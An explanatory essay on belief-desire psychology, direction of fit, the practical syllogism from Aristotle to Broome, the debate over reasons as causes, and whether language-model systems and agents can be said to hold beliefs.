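# Belief-desire models of agents and whether language models have beliefs

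## What beliefs, desires and language-model systems are

Belief-desire models explain an agent's action by what the agent wants and what the agent believes will achieve it. For example, someone leaving the house takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain and that an umbrella will keep the rain off. People explain and predict one another's actions in this way every day. A neighbour who knows that she hates getting wet and has seen a forecast of rain can guess that she will take an umbrella.

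Neither the belief nor the desire explains the action alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), a man named Gene believes that rain is coming but may still go out without an umbrella, because he enjoys singing in the rain. A belief leads to a particular behaviour only in combination with the person's other beliefs and desires. Cases like Gene's were therefore a strong objection to logical behaviourism, the view that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person tends to behave.

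People now talk about software in terms of beliefs and desires too. They say that a chatbot thinks the shop is closed, or that a coding assistant wanted the tests to pass. People disagree about whether these explanations describe language-model systems, the programs behind these products, or are only a convenient way of talking. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a wide range of views, from philosophers who think it is a category error to attribute beliefs to a language model to others who do so literally. Much of the disagreement is about what "belief" and "desire" mean, and some is about how the systems work.

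### Beliefs, desires and intentions

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are different sentences that express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental stance towards a proposition, and its standard form is "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else might doubt or fear that it does. Since people can take different attitudes to the same proposition, or content, a researcher who finds the information "it is raining" inside a machine has found at most a content, and has not thereby shown that the machine believes it.

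A belief is a state that represents the world as being some way and is meant to fit the world. Philosophers use the word for ordinary convictions, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and do not use it to imply faith or hesitation.

A desire is a state that sets a goal and moves the agent to make the world fit it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter, since she is disposed to act in a way that produces stuttering. The theory requires only a disposition to act, so a person can crave a mango and still not feel like going to the shop.

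Even the improved formula has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, becomes nervous, and serves that way as a result. The player fits the formula but does not want to double fault. Other philosophers have tried to define desire in terms of pleasure, the appearance of goodness, attention or reward-based learning, and some count any state with enough of the usual features as a desire. The action-based account is good enough for most purposes, though it defines desire partly in terms of belief. On this account, the stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on, other things being equal, if she believed she could satisfy either but not both.

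An intention is a commitment to a course of action that persists and constrains further planning. In his 1987 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes at length, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that even the strongest desire is not such a commitment. A person may want very much to spend Saturday by the sea and still be undecided. Once she intends to go, she stops reconsidering and starts working out which train to catch. Her plan is partial at first, and she fills it in as the day approaches. Intentions, unlike desires, must also be consistent with each other. She can want to be at the sea and in the mountains on the same Saturday, but on Bratman's view she cannot rationally intend both if she knows she can manage only one. Some philosophers still hope to reduce intention to desire plus a belief about means, and others deny that it is a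 mental state at all, but Bratman's description of its role in planning is useful whichever of them is right.

### Direction of fit

The phrase "meant to fit the world" comes from a story Elizabeth Anscombe told in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, and nothing else has gone wrong, the mistake is in what he did. If they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the detective's record, and philosophers say they have a mind-to-world direction of fit. Desires are like the shopping list and have a world-to-mind direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts other attitudes the same way, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire.

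In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a difference in causal role. When an agent has a perception with the content that not-p, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the agent to bring p about. On this account, it seems that one could test a machine's states for direction of fit by supplying contrary evidence and seeing which ones disappear.

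Sobel and Copp (2001) argued in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that the test fails. Their main objection is to its use of the word "perception". If the word means a mere appearance, the prediction is false, since an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. If it means an appearance that the agent accepts as accurate, then the agent already believes that not p, and the account uses belief to explain belief. They also gave the examples of Jim, whose belief that 2 + 2 = 4 no appearance will dislodge, and a fair-weather fan, who stops wanting her team to win as soon as it begins to lose. In their view, saying that beliefs *ought* to fit the world does not help, because one must still specify, without mentioning belief, what beliefs ought to respond to.

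These objections are strong against direction of fit as a definition that does not rely on the concept of belief. They are weaker against it as a description of how beliefs and desires normally differ. They also matter for experiments on machines. If a system maintains a claim despite contrary evidence, the experimenter has to find out whether it lacks a belief that responds to evidence or has treated the evidence as unreliable, like the driver with the puddles.

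### Standing beliefs and degrees of belief

A belief is occurrent while a person is actively thinking it and standing the rest of the time, when it is available but not in use. For example, Harry believes that plaid ties are hideous. He seldom thinks about this, but he keeps the belief in between, even when he is asleep. Desires can also be occurrent or standing. A man may want new skates for months but think about them only a few times.

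A person can have a standing belief without storing it separately in memory. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, in an ordinary sense, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on indefinitely. It is implausible that the brain stores each of these beliefs separately. Many philosophers therefore call them implicit, meaning that the person can quickly derive them from something she does store. Anyone looking for beliefs inside a system, biological or not, has to allow for beliefs that the system can derive but does not store.

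This section has so far treated belief as yes-or-no, but confidence comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Standard treatments connect credences to betting. Suppose someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. Her credence that it is open is 0.75, and she should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

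Lotteries suggest that having a high credence in something is different from believing it. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. Yet she may flatly believe that her son is at school with a credence well below that. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are distinct attitudes and, if so, which is more basic. So even if a probability obtained from a language model were a genuine credence, it would not automatically show what the model believes.

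### What "functional" means

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets warm enough. One thermostat may contain a bending metal strip and another a chip, but both are thermostats because of what they do. Functionalism is the view that, similarly, a mental state is a pain or a belief because of its role in the whole system, i.e. what typically causes it and what it typically causes. A pattern of activity in a brain and a state of a silicon machine could in principle have the same role.

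In the functional sense, a state counts as a belief because it responds to evidence and, together with goals, guides action and inference. For example, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. A person who believes one thing, and believes that a second thing follows from it, will typically come to believe the second. Believing that an action would achieve something one wants typically causes an intention to do it, unless one has a stronger conflicting desire. Philosophers disagree about whether a system must contain an inner representation to have beliefs in this sense, or whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough.

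In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. A thermostat can be thought of as having three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He held that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, but most useful for things whose structure is poorly known. Having a program's complete listing does not remove the need to ascribe beliefs to it, he argued, because its current state may be hard to observe and a full simulation may be too slow to be useful.

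A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold leads to only one response, but a person's belief that it will rain can lead her to take an umbrella, call off a picnic or leave the plants outside, depending on what she wants and what else she believes. Most of the interest in language models concerns states of this second kind, which can serve many goals.

Whether a system has states with that role is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be it. Millière and Buckner make the same separation for agency, saying that a limited capacity to act towards goals would not entail consciousness. Some philosophers reject this separation for belief. Galen Strawson holds that believing or desiring anything requires consciousness, and Declan Smithies takes belief to be a disposition to feel conviction. If they are right, a machine without experiences has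 no beliefs in the full sense, however well it behaves. One could still ask the functional question of whether its states respond to evidence and guide its actions.

### How a language-model system works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is made of many simple computing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network performs its task well, and they then stay fixed in ordinary use.

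The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model should give the token "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". To compute this probability, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list at every layer. In a transformer, the dominant design, a mechanism called attention lets each token's numbers draw on those of other tokens in the text. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can make the numbers for "it" reflect "class". The numbers that the units produce while they process a particular text are called activations. They change with every input, whereas what the network has learned in training is stored in its weights. Weights and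 activations might be compared to standing and occurrent beliefs, but the comparison holds only if the stored information plays the role of a belief.

The system writes a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running the network again on the longer text. It usually chooses tokens by sampling, which means drawing them at random but favouring likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly likelier tokens are favoured. The same question can therefore receive different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of a belief. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. It has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the reply in progress. A fact that is in neither the context window nor the weights cannot influence the reply.

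Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant, typically by training it further on example conversations and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Anyone who draws this inference overlooks post-training and treats the objective that shaped the system as a full description of what it does. Rejecting the inference does not show that language models have beliefs, but it does mean that answering the question requires examining the trained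 system, not just its training objective.

Post-training also teaches many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, which lets a model solve problems that need many steps in sequence. A chain of thought may not be a record of beliefs leading to a conclusion, even though it looks like one. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the written reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right.

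An agent, in the engineering sense, is a language model inside a program that connects it to tools such as web search, a calendar or a code editor. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Some agents also keep memory files, which are notes that the system writes during one task and loads into the context of a later one.

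Suppose a user asks such an agent to arrange a garden lunch for Friday. The agent looks up the forecast, books an indoor table and writes in its memory file that Friday will be wet. We would naturally say that the agent believed it would rain and wanted to keep the guests dry. The forecast was text in the context window. The general knowledge that rain spoils garden lunches came from the weights, and the activations combined the two as the system chose its next step. Any of these, or the whole arrangement, might play the role of the belief.

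We can also choose whether to treat the model, an instance or a persona as the believer. The model is the set of trained weights. An instance is those weights running on one context. A persona is the character the system presents, such as a courteous assistant with a name. Thousands of instances of one model can run at once under the same persona, each with a different forecast in its context.

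## The practical syllogism and its relation to modus ponens

The woman with the umbrella could put her reasoning as a short argument: she wants to stay dry, an umbrella will keep her dry, so she takes one. Philosophers call this a practical syllogism, meaning reasoning from an end and a belief about means to an action or an intention. It resembles a proof, but in a proof true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and it is not obvious what a desire and a belief could guarantee about taking an umbrella.

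The practical syllogism is usually compared with modus ponens, the valid rule that derives q from p and "if p then q". An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true. John Broome's *Practical Reasoning and Inference* describes someone who believes that if platypuses lay eggs they are not mammals, then sees one laying an egg and concludes that platypuses are not mammals. The conclusion is false because the "if" belief is false, but the inference is faultless.

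### Aristotle's examples and Anscombe's reading

In chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle asked why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He compared action with scientific inference. Someone who grasps two scientific premises together grasps the conclusion at once, while two practical premises result in an action. A man thinks that every man ought to walk and that he is a man, and he walks at once, unless something prevents him. A creature wants to drink, perceives that this is drink, and drinks. A longer example works back from the goal. I need a covering and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. To have a coat I must first have B, and to have B I must have A, so I start by getting A. Aristotle described the premises as "of the good and of the possible". One concerns something worth having, and the other concerns something within reach that would supply it.

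*The Rediscovery of Practical Syllogism in G.E.M. Anscombe's Philosophy* (Grimi, 2012) quotes similar cases at length from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In one, if everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet, then a man who can taste it and is not prevented must do so at once. Aristotle also used the pattern to explain weakness of will. A man may know that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry. He still eats badly because he lacks, or is not using, the knowledge that the food in front of him is of that kind.

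Aristotle did not use the expression "practical syllogism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he used inference as an analogy for how the perception of a desired object sets an animal moving, and he meant the analogy to cover insects as well as people. On that reading, which other scholars dispute, he was not offering a model of deliberation, and his examples should not be judged by whether they are valid. Some of them are invalid as arguments. The coat example has the form "I need A, every B is A, so I need B". Grimi points out that someone who needs a car does not therefore need a Ferrari, although every Ferrari is a car.

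Elizabeth Anscombe revived the practical syllogism in *Intention* (1957). In one of her examples, a man reflects that Vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is a man over 60, and that there are some pigs' tripes in front of him. He then takes some. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) explains that Anscombe thought it obvious that these premises do not prove that he will have some. She held that they show the point of having some, and that the conclusion is the action itself.

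She also denied that wanting is one of the premises. A farmer who wants a Jersey cow reasons "They have good Jerseys in the Hereford market, so I'll go there". The want explains why that fact about the market counts in favour of going. A want can be a premise, but then it has a different role. Small cites Anscombe's case of someone who wants to kill their parents and therefore sees a psychiatrist. That desire is one of the facts the person takes into account, and a different desire, to be rid of the trouble, leads them to make the appointment.

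Anscombe did not think that people recite such premises to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* recounts her best-known example, in which a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to send water up to a house, and sends the water to poison the people inside. If we ask him "Why are you doing that?" at each stage, his answers reveal an order of means and ends. Anscombe thought that this order is present whenever someone acts with an intention, so a practical syllogism may correctly describe why someone acted even if its steps never ran through her mind.

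### Why the usual form is invalid

Modern writers usually put the practical syllogism like this:

I want q.

I believe that if p then q.

So I do p.

In *Practical Syllogisms*, Kaneko (2024) describes a boy who wants to be an astronaut, believes he can be one if he attends a certain school, and decides to attend it. To test the argument's logic, we can remove the attitudes and keep their contents. If p is "I attend that school" and q is "I am an astronaut", the desire becomes q, the belief becomes "if p then q", and the decision becomes p. The argument therefore derives p from q and "if p then q", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

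Broome's main example makes the failure easy to see. You intend to go to a conference, and the question is whether to register in advance. In the form above, you want to attend, you believe that if you register in advance you will attend, and so you register. There are four possible combinations of registering and attending:

| p: you register in advance | q: you attend | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
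| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

If p is "you register in advance" and q is "you attend", the premises q and "if p then q" are both true when you register and attend. They are also true when you attend without registering in advance, perhaps because you paid at the door. In that case p is false, so the premises do not guarantee p.

Someone who wants q is not asserting that q is true, and usually it is not true yet, so it may seem unfair to leave out the attitudes. Kaneko argues that keeping them does not help, because no settled logic leads from "I want" and "I believe" to "I will". Nick Zangwill has proposed that the inference is valid because it is a norm that someone with such a desire and such a belief does p. Kaneko replies that this assumes what it was meant to establish. Yet nobody would criticise you for registering,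 so either the reasoning has some other form that is valid, or validity is the wrong standard for it.

### Von Wright's repair: necessary means

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright changed the belief to one about what the goal requires. *Practical Inference* (Zwart, Franssen and Kroes, 2018) starts from his example of a person who wants to make a hut habitable. Unless she heats it, it will not become habitable, so she must heat it. Her belief has the form "if not p, then not q", where p is the action and q is the goal. This is logically equivalent to "if q then p", which together with q gives p by modus ponens. For the conference, the belief becomes "if I do not register in advance, I shall not attend". If this belief is true and you will attend, it follows that you will register.

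The contents now form a valid argument, but the first premise is still a want. Nothing follows by ordinary logic about what she will do or must do from the fact that she *wants* the hut to be habitable. Von Wright argued in 1963 that practical inferences are "logically valid pieces of argumentation in their own right", so logicians should add them to the list of valid forms. Zwart and colleagues object that this merely stipulates that the inferences are valid. They suggest treating a person who wants an end as having put herself under an obligation to reach it. If every path from the present situation to a habitable hut includes heating it, then an obligation to heat the hut follows validly from an obligation to make it habitable. However, this approach fits intentions better than wants, because a person can want very much to spend Saturday by the sea without having put herself under any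 obligation to go.

Von Wright later restated the inference in *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972) as a way of understanding behaviour. The premises now concerned what an agent intends and what he considers necessary for it, and the conclusion was that he sets about doing what he considers necessary. Maranhão (2006), in *Von Wright e o Silogismo Prático como Método de Compreensão da Ação*, argues that the inference is deductively valid only as a test of whether an action is intelligible. He places it close to abduction, reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. For example, a passer-by who sees someone carrying firewood into a cold hut can work out what that person is probably trying to do and what she believes about stoves. We reason in this direction, from actions to beliefs and desires, when we use belief-desire models to explain other people's behaviour.

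The larger problem with von Wright's repair is that few means are necessary. Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2006), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, distinguish three relations between an action and an end. A weakly sufficient means may bring about the end, a strongly sufficient means will, and a necessary means is one without which the end will not come about. The boy's school is at best weakly sufficient. Eating a sandwich is sufficient to relieve hunger but not necessary, since soup would also work. If you can pay at the door, then "unless I register in advance, I shall not attend" is false, so von Wright's form does not support registering in advance, however sensible it would be.

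One could try to make a sufficient means necessary by describing the end more precisely. Perhaps the hungry person wanted to eat as quickly as possible, and the sandwich was the only way to do that. Small replies that she may have had no such further end. She may have picked the sandwich for no particular reason, or noticed only while choosing that it was quicker. He calls the idea that we must always look for the best means "a middle-class pathology", familiar to people who cannot buy anything without agonising over consumer reports. He adds that a necessary means is worth taking only if it belongs to a set of means that together are sufficient. Turning on the engine is necessary for driving to work, but it is pointless if the garage door will not open.

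### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

Anthony Kenny took sufficient means as the normal case and, in 1966, proposed a separate logic for them. Ordinary rules of inference keep us from moving from truths to falsehoods, and Kenny wanted rules that would keep us from moving from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that will not. His logic uses "fiats", which specify how things are to be. If p is the proposition "I register", then p! is the fiat "let me register".

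Kenny's logic reverses the direction of ordinary inference. Whenever ordinary logic allows us to derive B from A, Kenny's allows us to derive A! from B!. For example, "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person whose aim is to hug someone may conclude "let me hug Fred". We can also use beliefs as premises. From the aim q! and a belief r, we may derive p! whenever p and r together entail q. This rule gives the right result for the conference example, where the aim is to attend and the belief is that if you register you will attend. "I register" and that belief together entail "I attend" by modus ponens, so you may conclude "let me register". Modus ponens is still used here, but from the means to the end, to check that the plan will succeed.

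Kenny's rules allow far too many inferences. "I register and throw my laptop in the river" entails "I register", so by the reversed rule, anyone who may conclude "let me register" may also conclude "let me register and throw my laptop in the river". The larger plan would still get you to the conference. Anscombe thought it absurd that one could add arbitrary extras to a plan, and Kenny came to accept that his logic was incomplete. Price, in *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004), quotes Kenny's admission that without a further logic of action it was "a wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases and useful only to fairy godmothers". King Midas was granted his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

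Kenny's logic also excludes inferences to means that are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose you want to attend an event and believe that you must register, but that the organisers may still turn you away. Clearly you should register, but Kenny's rules do not lead to "let me register", because "I register" and "if I attend, I have registered" do not entail "I attend".

In an essay written in 1974, Anscombe concluded that practical inference needs no logic of its own. Suppose that if certain substances are in the soil, the plants will be fed with them, and that if the plants are fed with them, they will grow spectacularly. A scientist who finds the substances in the soil can predict spectacular growth, and a gardener who wants such growth can decide to add them. Both rely on the same conditionals, connected in the same way, but they use them differently. Small compares the two uses to travelling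 one road in opposite directions, although he thinks practical reasoning differs in form more than Anscombe allowed.

Anscombe's account also answers the charge of affirming the consequent. The gardener wants the plants to grow and *makes it true* that the substances are in the soil. She does not infer from the growth that they are there. Likewise, you do not infer that you have registered from the fact that you will attend. Anscombe accepted that the end often does not determine which of several sufficient means to take.

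### Broome's rule and the instrumental requirement

Broome builds the attitudes into the rule itself. On his account, reasoning operates on pairs, each made up of a proposition and the attitude that the person takes towards it. Modus ponens for beliefs and the corresponding practical rule then look like this:

From (p; belief) and (if p then q; belief), derive (q; belief).

From (p; intention) and (if p then q; belief), derive (q; intention).

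In the practical rule, p is the end and q is something that the end requires. For example, you intend to attend the conference, you believe that if you attend, you will have registered in advance, and so you form an intention to register. The rule resembles modus ponens, with intentions in place of the beliefs that p and that q.

Broome argues that this simple rule is incorrect. Suppose you have left your registration to your secretary because such things are beyond you. You still intend to attend and believe that you will not attend unless you register, but you could not correctly conclude by intending to register. Or suppose you can get there only by taking a lift with an efficient colleague, who will make sure you register. Your registration is then a side effect of how you get there, and again you could not correctly conclude by intending it.

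He thinks the simple rule looks right because "I shall attend" can express either an intention or a belief. If all three statements in the argument express beliefs, it is a correct use of modus ponens. But it could then give you at most the belief that you will register. And if you think that registering depends on your intending to, you normally won't believe that you will register until you have the intention.

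To deal with such cases, Broome defines two expressions. A means m is *implied by* an end e if, were m not to happen, e would for that reason not happen. And m is *up to you now* if, were you not to intend m now, m would for that reason not happen. His instrumental requirement is then:

Rationality requires that if you intend an end e, believe that m is a means implied by e, and believe that m is up to you now, then you intend m.

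This does not require a belief that m is the only possible means. A traveller may know that she could fly to the conference, but also that she would stay at home if she did not take the train. Broome grants that there is probably also a requirement to intend the means one believes is best, but he does not know how to state it accurately.

The brackets in Broome's formula place the whole conditional under "requires", which philosophers call wide scope. On a narrow-scope version, if you have the intention and the beliefs, then rationality requires you to intend m. This would mean that rationality requires Anscombe's poisoner to intend to pump the poisoned water. The wide-scope version requires only that he not hold his end and his beliefs while failing to intend the means, so he can comply by giving up the murder.

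The same issue arises for what von Wright called technical norms, such as "If you want to make the hut habitable, you must heat it". Combined with "You want to make the hut habitable", this norm gives "You must heat it" by modus ponens. Von Wright was unsure whether technical norms are true or false. Zwart and colleagues report that Ilkka Niiniluoto counts this one as true exactly when heating is necessary for making the hut habitable. On that reading, "You must heat it" need not mean more than that you will not get what you want otherwise, and the poisoner's "must" can be read the same way.

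Wide scope has its own difficulty, because you could also satisfy the requirement by dropping your belief that registration is needed, while still intending to attend and not intending to register. Broome agrees that it would be absurd to reason this way. He therefore separates what rationality requires from what makes reasoning correct, and proposes that reasoning is correct when rationality *permits* you to base the new attitude on the old ones. You may base an intention to register on your intention to attend and your beliefs about registration, but you may not base a change of mind about the registration rules on your reluctance to register.

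Permissions also fit the timing of reasoning better than requirements do. If registration is open for another month, you can rationally have no intention to register today, but you could also correctly reason your way to one. If you wait until the last moment, you must have the intention at once, which leaves no time to reason your way to it. Broome admits that he has little to say about why rationality permits some of these steps and prohibits others, so his theory describes correct practical reasoning better than it explains it.

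### What the conclusion is, and what can defeat it

Aristotle and Anscombe took the conclusion of practical reasoning to be an action, and Small lists Jonathan Dancy among the recent philosophers who agree. Broome and Michael Bratman take it to be an intention. Joseph Raz defends the view that practical reasoning is ordinary reasoning about what one ought to do. An advantage of Raz's view is that familiar logic applies to ought-judgements, since they can be true or false. But you could conclude that you ought to register and then do nothing, and Anscombe complained that such reasoning is practical only in its subject matter. The action view oddly implies that if you reason well but the registration website then crashes, you never reached a conclusion. The intention view avoids both problems, since an intention is more than a judgement and you can form one even if the website crashes.

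Whatever the conclusion is, further information can defeat it. A valid deduction stays valid however many premises we add, but the case for eating the tripes can fail if we learn that the man is a vegetarian, that he is full, or that the tripes are someone else's dinner. If you learn that the conference is cancelled, registering is no longer a means to attending. If you learn that it falls on the day of your sister's wedding, registering would still get you there, but you have a competing end to weigh against it. Even if nothing defeats the reasoning, a person can decline a sufficient means without being irrational, as when the man has already taken his Vitamin X as a pill.

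### Why a rule of action cannot be one more premise

Kaneko notes that Gilbert Harman denied in 1976 that the practical syllogism belongs to logic. His denial rests on a distinction he applied to all reasoning. Logic concerns which propositions follow from which, whereas reasoning is a process in which a person changes her beliefs or intentions. By modus ponens, q follows from p and "if p then q", but a person who believes both premises may have reason to give one up instead of believing q. For example, someone who believes that egg-laying animals cannot be mammals, but is certain that platypuses are mammals, should give up the first belief when she sees a platypus lay an egg. People may also need to give up intentions. Price imagines people who have resolved, "We will destroy your cities if you try to destroy ours." If the attack comes, it may be wiser for them to abandon the resolution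 than to carry it out.

An inference can also be valid without being correct reasoning. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, may follow from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Broome points out that a person who does not know whether it follows would not be reasoning correctly if she inferred the conjecture directly from the axioms. If the validity of an argument neither requires someone to draw its conclusion nor is enough to make drawing it reasonable, then the invalidity of the usual practical schema is much less damaging than it first appears.

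Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed why reasoning needs something besides premises. The Tortoise accepts two propositions about a triangle:

(A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to each other.

(B) Two sides of this triangle are each equal to a third thing.

The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and has Achilles write it down with the others, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise grants that too. Achilles tells him that logic will now "take you by the throat", and the Tortoise asks him to write that down as well. Months later they are still adding premises. Lander University's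 *A Commentary on "Achilles and the Tortoise"* draws the moral that one cannot treat a rule of inference as a premise, because a further rule is then needed to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion.

The Tortoise's regress also arises in practical reasoning. Suppose you intend to attend a conference. You also believe that you must register in order to attend and that registering is up to you now, but you don't form the intention to register. A friend tells you that people in your position ought to intend to register. You agree but still don't form the intention. The friend adds that anyone who accepts this principle ought to act on it, and you agree with that too. At some point you have to move from your existing attitudes to the intention, and accepting another principle can't replace that step. Similarly, a rule stored in a program has no effect until some procedure applies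 it.

Broome takes reasoning to consist in following a rule, and people can follow a rule without being able to state it, as they do with the rules of grammar. A small child who has never heard of the instrumental requirement will push a chair up to the cupboard to reach the biscuits. Being able to state the requirement also doesn't guarantee following it, since a philosopher can recite it and still miss a registration deadline.

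## How a belief and a desire cause an action

A practical syllogism can show that an action made sense to the person who did it, but not what caused it. Suppose the woman with the umbrella wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will keep her dry, but she picks it up on her way out only because she promised to return it to a friend. She has the desire and the belief, but they do not explain why she took the umbrella. To explain the action by her wish to stay dry is to claim that this wish, together with her belief, caused it.

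### Whether belief can motivate without desire

David Hume held that belief alone does not move us. He wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". A forecast of rain gives the woman no motive to act unless she cares about staying dry or about something else that rain would affect. Neil Sinhababu divides the modern Humean theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about means, and no other mental states. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. If the second claim is right, reasoning can lead someone who wants to be healthy to want to give up smoking, but it cannot give her a concern for health in the first place.

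Michael Smith used direction of fit to argue that every motivating reason includes a desire. Having a motivating reason involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. Smith held that only desires are states of that kind. This last premise needs an account of direction of fit that sorts mental states correctly, so Sobel and Copp's objections to such accounts threaten the argument.

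Opponents of the Humean view deny that beliefs and goal-setting states are always distinct. Mark Platts and John McDowell, according to Smith (1989), hold that cognitive states, such as beliefs, can be motivating reasons by themselves. On this view, someone who fully appreciates that a stranger is in pain and that she could help may need no further desire to motivate her. Humeans reply that moral education gives many people both moral beliefs and a desire to act on them, so the two usually occur together. They also point to depression, in which a person may still believe that she ought to phone her friends but lose all motivation to do it. Such beliefs therefore do not always motivate, though they might still do so without a separate desire in other cases. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that we can always say that a person wanted to do what she did, but that this "want" may be just the fact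 that some consideration moved her.

Much of this dispute depends on how broadly one uses the word "desire". Both sides can agree that something has to set a goal, and that a plain factual belief, such as the belief that it will rain, does not set one.

### Davidson's argument from "because"

Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) opens with a 1963 paper that defends two claims about what he called a primary reason. The first is that a primary reason has two parts: a pro attitude towards actions with some property, and a belief that the action, under a certain description, has that property. "Pro attitude" covers wants, urges, tastes, moral views and much else. It need not involve approval, since a man may want all his life to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing.

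The description matters because one action can be described in several ways. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He has done one thing, but his wish for light explains it only when it is described as flipping the switch. He had no reason for alerting the prowler.

Davidson's second claim is that the primary reason causes the action. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help. All of this could be true even if he exercises only because his doctor told him to for his back. Davidson proposed that causation distinguishes "he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight" from "he exercises *and* he wants to lose weight". He did not claim to have proved this, but argued that his opponents had no satisfactory alternative account of "because".

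### The case that reasons are not causes

When Davidson's paper appeared, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they denied that even the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" states a cause of the kneeling. Schumann defends this older view in *Practical reasoning as normative reasoning* (2014), using arguments from Elizabeth Anscombe, Abraham Melden, Peter Hacker and others.

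Anscombe argued that you have to investigate to find out why your leg twitches as you fall asleep, but you know why you are going for a walk without observing yourself. Davidson agreed that people usually know their reasons without evidence, but he did not think it followed that reasons are not causes. He added that people can be wrong about their reasons. You may want to save Charles pain and also want him out of the way, and be mistaken about which motive led you to poison him. Such a mistake is hard to understand unless there is a fact about which motive led you to act.

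Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. We cannot describe Peter's desire to travel to Jamaica without mentioning travelling to Jamaica, and if he is free to go but never does, we stop believing that he wants to. Davidson replied that logical connections depend on how we describe events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause. Desires also show in feelings and other behaviour, so Peter's friends may know that he wants to go to Jamaica long before he buys a ticket.

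Schumann also points out that a reason can lie in the future or never come about, as when someone travels to London for an exhibition that the gallery has cancelled. A causalist can answer that the traveller's present belief in the exhibition caused the journey. Schumann objects that this confuses reasons with attitudes, since a man's reason for running off the road is the approaching truck, not his belief that a truck is approaching. Esterhazy (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, calls this kind of view normative realism and contrasts it with psychologism, the view that reasons are mental states. Even if we reserve the word "reason" for the truck, we need the belief to explain why the man runs, because he would stay where he was if he didn't notice the truck and would run if he only imagined one.

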